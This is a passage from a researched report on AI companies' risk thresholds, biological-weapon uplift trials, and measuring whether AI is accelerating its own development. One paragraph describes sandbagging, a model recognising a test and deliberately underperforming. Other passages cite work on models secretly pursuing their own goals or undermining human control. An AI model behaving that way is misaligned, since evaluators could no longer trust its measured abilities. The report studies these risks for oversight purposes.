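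These levels depend on the term "severe harm", which the framework's glossary does not define. Stelling and colleagues had already criticised this gap in an earlier version. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Elsewhere the company had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify. The six external reviewers who wrote the paper could not check the argument without a definition, so they chose their own: losses above 1 billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. OpenAI's financial threshold, hundreds of billions of dollars, is more than a hundred times higher, so the same model could be above the reviewers'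 threshold and below OpenAI's.

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant but not severe", which makes the missing definition more important. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at GovAI, a research organisation, points out that the critical and tracked levels for weapons differ only in the words "severe" and "significant", and that the company does not explain where one ends and the other begins.

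### The zone of ambiguity

Even with a precise threshold, a company must decide whether a model has reached it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that this had been harder than it expected. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but testing methods could not establish whether they had passed it. Anthropic gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

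When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. As a precaution, it applied safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same standard to a model called Astra, saying that the company could not rule out a Critical level of ability.

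This standard reverses the burden of proof. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If its staff can't make that case, the company adds safeguards even though nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. Google DeepMind uses the same standard for one of the levels it tracks, which a model reaches when it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The GovAI post calls this definition vague because the company does not say which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level.

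The reversed burden of proof lets a company act under uncertainty, but it gives outsiders little reason to agree. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to take similar measures, but its own doubts left it with a weak public case. Outside checks can also depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic must obtain external review of a risk report if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic concludes that the model falls short, review is not automatic, although the oversight trust can still request it.

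OpenAI has been moving towards arguments about safety as a whole. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those industries. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

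Another response is to choose a threshold that is easier to measure. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed basing thresholds on perplexity alongside other tests in an essay published on 30 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Developers can calculate perplexity exactly for a fixed set of texts, so there would be little doubt about when a model had crossed the threshold. But perplexity does not measure whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, and people would still have to decide why a particular perplexity mattered.

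### How likely is likely enough?

Whether a mere possibility justifies safeguards depends on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, in the sense that releasing it without extra safeguards would lead to a loss *L*. The safeguards cost *C* and avert a share *e* of the loss. The expected costs are

without safeguards: *pL*

with safeguards: *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*

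Safeguards are the better choice when the expected cost with them is lower. Subtracting (1 − *e*)*pL* from both expressions leaves *C* on one side and *epL* on the other, so the rule is to act if

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion, the loss would be $200 billion, and the safeguards would avert half of it. Then *C*/(*eL*) is 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1%, and the company should act if it thinks the chance of danger is above 1%.

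Now suppose experts initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and testers have a proxy test that dangerous models pass (meaning they succeed at the worrying task) 90% of the time and harmless ones 30% of the time. Among 1,000 models, 50 would be dangerous, of which 45 would pass. Of the 950 harmless ones, 285 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 45 in 330 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%. A model that fails has a 5 in 670 chance, or about 0.7%. The test is useful because the company should apply safeguards after a pass but not after a fail.

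As models improve, they may all pass the test, whether or not they are dangerous. A pass then provides no information, and the estimated chance that the model is dangerous stays at 5%. That is above the 1% threshold for safeguards, so the company should still apply them. This is the reasoning behind "cannot rule out". 19 out of 20 such precautions would concern harmless models, so a false alarm doesn't by itself show that the decision was wrong.

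Once the test has stopped working, however, the whole decision depends on the 5% estimate. "Cannot rule out" could describe a chance of 5% or of 0.1%, and in this example only the higher figure would justify the safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which figure a company has in mind. Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of twelve developers and found none that stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. The share of harm that safeguards would avert is often unclear too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards.

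The result also depends on whose losses count. The company pays for the safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the harm. If the company counted only its own share of the loss, say 10 out of 200, the probability needed to justify safeguards would rise from 1% to 20%. The company would then release the model without safeguards even if the model passed the working test.

Losing a good test matters little when safeguards are cheap. In the example, applying safeguards to every model has an expected cost of 6, while applying them only after a pass has an expected cost of 5.83. If safeguards cost 8 instead of 1, the bar for applying them rises to 8%. The best choice without a test is then to do nothing, at an expected cost of 10. Using the test reduces this to 8.14, which makes the test worth about eleven times as much as before. Real safeguards may also be getting more expensive. Anthropic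 says that it could introduce ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", but that some protections it once envisaged for higher levels might be impossible for a single company. Halting development at Critical, as OpenAI has undertaken to do, would also be far more expensive than filtering biology questions, so it needs stronger evidence.

### The cost of acting too early

AI companies face the same "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for policymakers, a choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, mentioned two ways to ease it. Measures can take effect automatically when new evidence of risk appears, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both work well if the evidence eventually becomes clear. If it stays ambiguous, automatic measures may never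 take effect, and a developer that has to prove safety may never be able to release a harmless model.

Some drawbacks of precaution are easy to see. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. Filters can also refuse legitimate questions from biologists. Google DeepMind weighs such drawbacks explicitly. It decided against recommending its higher levels of security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because defenders could use AI too, and judged that the harm to innovation was probably not warranted. It recommends exceptional security for models that could fully automate AI research, despite substantial harm to innovation.

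Precaution can also cause harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance, because both acting and not acting carry risks and the principle forbids both. Holding back the substation model described earlier keeps it from attackers, but also from utilities that could use it to find and repair their flaws. If leaving those flaws unrepaired would cause losses of 30, the total loss from holding the model back is 31, not 1. With the other figures unchanged, the company should then hold it back only if the chance of danger is above 31%. Releasing the model to vetted utilities first would avoid much of this loss.

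Under this decision rule, evidence can also stop affecting the decision. If the possible loss is 20,000 instead of 200, the bar falls from 1% to 0.01%. A model that fails the test still has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, which is far above the new bar. No realistic test could then justify a release without safeguards, and the decision depends almost entirely on how large a disaster someone imagines. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for catastrophic AI risks because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. Their objection is strong when experts' estimates fall on both sides of the bar, but weaker when safeguards are cheap and every serious estimate is above the bar, since the company then doesn't need to know which estimate is right.

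If other developers sell similar models without safeguards, an attacker can use one of those instead. One company's safeguards might then avert only 5% of the loss instead of half, which would raise the bar from 1% to 10%. With a 5% chance of danger, the company would have no reason to act alone. But if three developers all applied the safeguards, they would avert half the loss at a total cost of 3. The bar would then be 3%, below the 5% chance of danger, so all three should act.

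Anthropic gave a similar reason for its 2026 policy, which now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world might end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. In November, OpenAI called for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage.

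## How does a test result become an estimate of a real-world effect?

Any rule for deciding on safeguards needs a probability of harm and an estimate of the loss. Testers start with much less, such as the share of biology questions that a model answers correctly. To get from there to an effect on the world, someone has to estimate seven things in turn:

1. the model's score on a test
2. its full ability, once skilled people have got the most out of it
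3. the help it gives a real user with a single task
4. that user's chance of completing a whole project
5. the number of people who try
6. the response of defenders
7. the final effect, such as deaths in an epidemic

Analysts have plenty of evidence about test scores but very little about final effects. Errors in estimating effects from scores go in different directions, so an analyst can't correct for them just by adding a safety margin.

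*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is one of the few attempts to follow the chain to its end. In its scenario, an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people with enough education and money by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who could also manage it outside ideal conditions, and the share who would want to. Righetti then multiplies the result by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

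Suppose a trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI also helped attackers with planning. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added new safeguards. The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% for the first estimate and from 0.15% to 13% for the second. Several of the uncertain factors are the same in both scenarios, so the sevenfold rise is probably more reliable than either percentage.

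### Test score and full ability

AI models overtook human experts on several tests of biological knowledge in 2025. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight tests. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems, OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a version of this test with images, while experts scored 0.221.

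These comparisons can overstate the models' ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues as they would at work. A few participants in the same study found the full questions from two public tests online. If a model saw such questions in training, as it may have, its score partly reflects memory.

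A score more often understates a model's full ability, though. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues counted a model's refusal to answer as zero, although a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Davidson and colleagues found that cheap additions such as search tools can also bring out abilities that a plain test misses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises developers to give testers a version that needs no tricks to get past its safeguards, and to let them add tools and train the model further on biology.

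A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A longer test reduces random error but does not fix this, because a model that underperforms on every question will look just as weak after a thousand questions as after a hundred. Testers can make the test look more like ordinary use, or check whether a little extra training produces a suspiciously large jump in the score.

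### Help to a real user

Zhang and colleagues gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading AI models from 2025, and the rest had only the internet. They worked entirely on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. The group with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that included an expert comparison.

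The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a test of the model alone tends to overstate the help a novice would get. The gap may narrow as people gain experience with AI, and it may already be smaller for people who know some biology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

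Studies of written plans have produced different results with different models. According to the review, an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Later, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that those using Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. A 2024 Anthropic experiment with basic laboratory work found no evidence of a benefit.

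A person with a plan still has to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that hands-on skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge because people usually learn it by practice and find it hard to write down.

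*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

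Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, and so did five with only the internet (6.6%).

### What a null result can exclude

The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two success rates. Their ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

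The trial did exclude the large effects that many people expected. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and a standard calculation from that result gives an upper limit of about 13% for the true success rate with AI under the trial's conditions. That is well below 40.4%, and below the 27% that a panel of forecasters and experts had predicted.

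AI could still have doubled the odds of success. That would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting such an increase. Its chance of detecting a tripling of the odds was 73%. This chance, called the trial's power, was low because only nine people across both groups finished.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at about 85%. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust, because researchers can choose, even unintentionally, the method that gives the more interesting answer. But other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates, and people with AI were ahead at 21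 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

The modest benefit is much smaller than the fourfold gain on computer tasks, perhaps partly because participants lacked hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it.

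But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing components, which a person could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who got far enough to request materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. According to the notebooks, 27 used the wrong components in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

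So the success rate at the hands-on part may have been 41% (12 out of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56). If better advice had led all 60 to the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice seems to have been a good part of the barrier, and better models could remove that part.

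### Why a slow trial describes an older model

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Models can improve during a trial because participants need weeks to do the work and developers keep releasing new models. Participants in the Hong trial got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. If a stronger model comes out every four months, results that take eight months are two generations old when published.

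METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a researcher who helped run the trial, adds that a team of four spent more than a year preparing it. A developer typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Organisers can speed up recruitment and analysis, but they can't shorten the participants' work much without changing what they are measuring.

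By November 2026, nobody had published a trial of hands-on work with that year's models. The nearest evidence is from a writing task described in *Section 2*, in which Anthropic asked people to write a virology protocol with help from Claude Mythos Preview. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than with Opus 4.6, so differences of about one failure may well be chance.

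Anthropic also asked experts to judge how much the model could help. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, described as a "force multiplier", and no one gave the highest rating, according to the companion summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. Such ratings are quick to collect, but they measure opinions, and experts greatly overestimated how well the novices in the Hong trial would do. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median virologist expected success rates of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

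Experts are also possible users of the AI. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts is more important than help to novices and will come first. If so, a null result for novices would provide little reassurance. But trials with experts are harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is new research.

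Since each new model can't have its own trial, METR proposes running a new trial about every six months, with quick tests on the models in between. Each trial would show how much a model with a given test score helps people in practice. A single trial can't show how fast that help grows as scores rise. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the Hong trial would find. After the forecasters learned the 2025 results, their median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the advice has improved, those figures may be too low.

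### From single tasks to a whole project

Trials tend to overstate the chance that someone would complete every step needed for a successful attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials and hourly pay. They also simplified some of the tasks and never required participants to combine their results into one continuous project. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, whereas Righetti estimates that among people who spend at least a month making a weapon for such an attack, only a third would continue for three months and about 8% for a year.

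The trial may also underestimate real-world success, because its participants could not work outside their sessions or ask anyone for help. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They may be right about the skills, but their argument does not provide a success rate.

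The gain from AI is even harder to carry over from a task to a project. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project has five steps and that a novice has a 20% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,100. Now suppose AI makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, raising the chance to 28%. The chance of completing the project becomes

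0.28⁵ = 0.0017,

or about 1 in 580. The project has gained

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 times.

A modest benefit at each step has produced a large one overall, but any error in the estimate compounds too. At the lower end of Hong and colleagues' interval, AI multiplies the project's success rate by 0.74⁵, or about 0.2, so it prevents about four out of five successes. At the upper end, it multiplies the rate by 2.62⁵, or about 120.

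That range depends on three assumptions, and relaxing any of them makes it narrower.

The first assumption is that the error is the same at every step, so if 1.4 is too low for one step, it is equally too low for all of them. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty over five steps is then about 2.2 times (the square root of five) the uncertainty of one step, instead of five times, and the range shrinks to between about 1.3 and 22. The truth is probably between these cases, because some errors, such as those from novices using AI poorly, affect every step, while others affect only one.

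The second assumption is that each step starts with a small chance of success. No chance can exceed 100%, so a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double its chance. Five such steps can raise the overall chance by at most a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

The third assumption is that success at one step is independent of success at the others. In practice, a careful person who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. In the extreme case, the same 20% of people succeed at every step without AI, and the same 28% succeed at every step with it. AI then makes the whole project only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, no matter how many steps it has.

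| Assumption about the five steps | Central gain for the project | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, low starting chances, same error at each | 5.4 | 0.2 to 120 |
| As above, but with unrelated errors | 5.4 | 1.3 to 22 |
| As in the first row, but starting chances of 50% | 5.4 | 0.2 to 32 |
| The same people succeed at every step | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.6 |

The Hong trial's results are a reason for caution about multiplying gains across tasks. If AI raised success on each of three independent tasks by a factor of 1.4, it would raise success on all three together by a factor of 2.7. But the trial's modeled gain for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Overlap between the people who succeeded at different tasks may explain part of the difference. AI may also have helped less with those three tasks.

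### People who try and people who stop them

No trial can measure how many people would try to make a biological weapon. Righetti relies on past cases and expert judgement, and estimates that about 20 million science graduates worldwide have enough money for the equipment and that about 0.03 per million of them would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year. That comes to 0.6 people a year, so a difference of a few people would change the estimate greatly.

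Counting everyone who could succeed as a threat greatly overstates the danger, because almost none of them want to hurt anyone. But assuming that AI doesn't change the number of attempts may understate it, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. Righetti's scenario with AI doubles the share of graduates who would try. Companies' records provide a little evidence about attempts. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Such research can also have legitimate purposes, so these cases are not a count of would-be attackers.

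Defenders also respond, and an estimate that ignores them will usually be too high. Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, which is right for measuring ability, but most people can't use such models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models says that the version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards in biology. But safeguards may not stop much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards.

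Other defences work outside the model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Science* report on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on vaccines as well as on preventing misuse, so AI may reduce the harm from an outbreak even if it makes one more likely. Nobody yet knows how much these measures will achieve, but an analyst can give two estimates, one with today's defences and one with those that governments have already funded.

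### The final effect

A large gain in a trial need not produce an equally large rise in risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Hong trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast for the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory led to a little more than a twofold rise in forecast risk. One reason may be that their definition of such outbreaks includes accidents, and helping novices has little effect on how often professional laboratories have leaks. In Righetti's scenario, which excludes accidents, the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises from about 1% to 11%, and the risk rises sevenfold.

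Neither estimate can be checked against much experience. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. A decade without an epidemic would not show much either, because even if the yearly chance of one were 1.0%, as in Righetti's scenario with AI, there would be a 90% chance of such a decade.

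An increase in smaller, more frequent attacks would still be hard to detect by counting them. If there would be 0.2 successful attacks a year without AI (one every five years), and AI multiplies that rate by 1.4, as in the last row of the table, the new rate is 0.28 a year. Over ten years, the expected number of attacks rises from 2 to 2.8.

If attacks occur independently, a decade at the higher rate would still have a 47% chance of two attacks or fewer, no more than the old average. If an analyst takes five or more attacks in a decade as a sign that the rate has risen, chance alone would produce a false alarm in about 5% of decades with no change in the rate. With the rise to 0.28, the analyst would detect the change only about 15% of the time. This assumes that the analyst knows the old rate exactly and hears of every attack. If the gain were 5.4 times instead, the expected number of attacks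 would be almost 11, and the analyst would detect the change 98% of the time.

### The measurement that would help most

The expected number of attacks depends heavily on how many people would try. If AI does not change the number of people who try, that number cancels out of the ratio of attacks with AI to attacks without it. The widest range in the five-step example comes from the chance of completing a whole project, and researchers can measure at least part of that chance.

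The most useful addition would be a larger trial that follows the same people through consecutive steps with a current model. Researchers would then not have to multiply separate estimates or guess how much success at one step depends on success at another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If they found a doubling, the 95% interval around it would run from about 1.2 to 3.3, far narrower than 0.2 to 120.

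The Hong trial cost 1.9 million dollars, and METR regards finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Fewer novices would finish a longer project, and a trial in which almost nobody in either group succeeds can't show much about the effect of AI. The organisers might therefore have to allow more time or recruit people with some laboratory training.

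## How soon would the effects show in data, and could they be traced to AI?

The pace of AI research and the growth of an economy have no comparison group, so analysts have to ask whether the trend has changed (detection) and whether AI changed it (attribution). Analysts can answer either question without the other. For example, payroll records could prove that jobs for junior writers fell without settling why. A hospital may also know that an AI tool saved a particular patient even though the hospital's death rate, which varies from month to month, has not visibly changed.

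Both questions are easier to answer for AI research than for the economy. New models appear every few months and their makers test them heavily, whereas economic effects depend on millions of firms.

### Has AI progress sped up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year.

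Epoch AI tested for a change of trend by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. On three of four measures, it found strong evidence that progress was faster than a single straight line from 2023 would imply. The main cause seems to have been a new kind of model, the reasoning model. If so, analysts detected a real acceleration but would have been wrong to attribute it to AI systems doing research.

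Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR's November study found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The interval is good evidence of some acceleration, but it doesn't establish a doubling because it includes values well below 2.

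Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate, because it includes models that Anthropic finished between July and October but had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for a released model, Haiku 5.5, gave a lower figure of 1.7. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace.

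Anthropic's own assessments have been more cautious. In September the company had found no sustained doubling, although its document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. In a September essay, Dario Amodei urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His alarm is some evidence that insiders saw an acceleration, but it gives outsiders no figure to check.

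Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 20% higher, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much AI systems have improved generally.

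Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### How long a doubling takes to show

An invented example shows why such judgements come late. Suppose an index has risen by 15 points a year for long enough that the trend is well known, and the rate then doubles to 30. Readings arrive quarterly and scatter randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points.

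An analyst fits a straight line to the readings taken since the change. The standard error of its slope, a measure of how far chance is likely to push the estimate from the truth, is

standard error = scatter / √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

With readings at 0, 3 and 6 months, the average date is 3 months, and the outer readings are a quarter of a year from it. The standard error is therefore

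2 / √(0.25² + 0² + 0.25²) ≈ 5.7 points a year.

The new slope differs from the old one by 15 points a year, or about 2.7 standard errors. Analysts often require a difference of two standard errors, so three readings are enough. Two readings, three months apart, would have given a difference of only 1.3 standard errors.

With a scatter of 4 points, the analyst needs a fourth reading. Smaller accelerations take much longer to detect.

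| Change in pace | Scatter (points) | Readings needed | Time since the change | Progress by then, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 2 | 3 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Doubled | 4 | 4 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1.3 times | 2 | 6 | 15 months | about 20 months |
| 1.3 times | 4 | 9 | 24 months | about 31 months |

These times are optimistic because, even after a true doubling, the measured difference would by chance fall below two standard errors about a quarter of the time in the first row and nearly half the time in the second. The times also hold only if the analyst knows the old trend exactly.

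Epoch's published ranges for individual models suggest a measurement error of around 1 to 1.5 points. Models also vary around the trend for other reasons, so a scatter of 2 points is plausible. The uncertainty grows when a test runs out of hard questions. METR's best-known test estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the test's hardest problems, so it was difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration at the time was real or a statistical artefact.

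A quicker method is to compare each reading with the old trend line. Six months after the doubling, the index should be 7.5 points above that line, nearly four times the smaller scatter. But a single jump would look the same. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd examined the spring 2026 rise in scores and warned that one striking result might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer could not sustain. If so, later models would improve at the old pace from a higher starting point, and only further readings could reveal this.

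### Did AI cause the speed-up?

AI companies hire researchers and buy chips at the same time as their models improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that the total staff of leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company's researchers grow 2.5-fold and account for a third of its research effort, while computing power grows 3.3-fold and accounts for the rest. Total effort then grows by

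2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0 times a year,

without any help from AI. Fast progress is therefore no evidence that AI is doing the research.

An acceleration is better evidence, because steady growth in staff and chips would not normally cause one. Something must have started growing faster, and METR is confident that it was not training compute. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

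Tracing an effect to AI still takes longer than detecting it, because the possible causes tend to increase together. If a company doubles its staff, its chips and its use of AI in the same year, almost any division of credit among the three would fit that year's results. Analysts need a period in which one of these grows without the others, or an experiment that withholds AI from some projects. They must also allow for a delay, since an idea that AI helps find in spring may not improve a finished model until autumn. Much of the data is also private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers.

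A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible allows a more direct test, because it records each improvement separately. The 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The models made only small contributions. The test measures what AI can add alone, but it leaves out what people achieve with AI's help, which METR was told is still the main source of the speed-up at Anthropic.

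Asking those people has not produced a reliable answer. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions like those in its own survey.

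A large gain for individuals can also be compatible with a much smaller one for the company. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the time needed falls to

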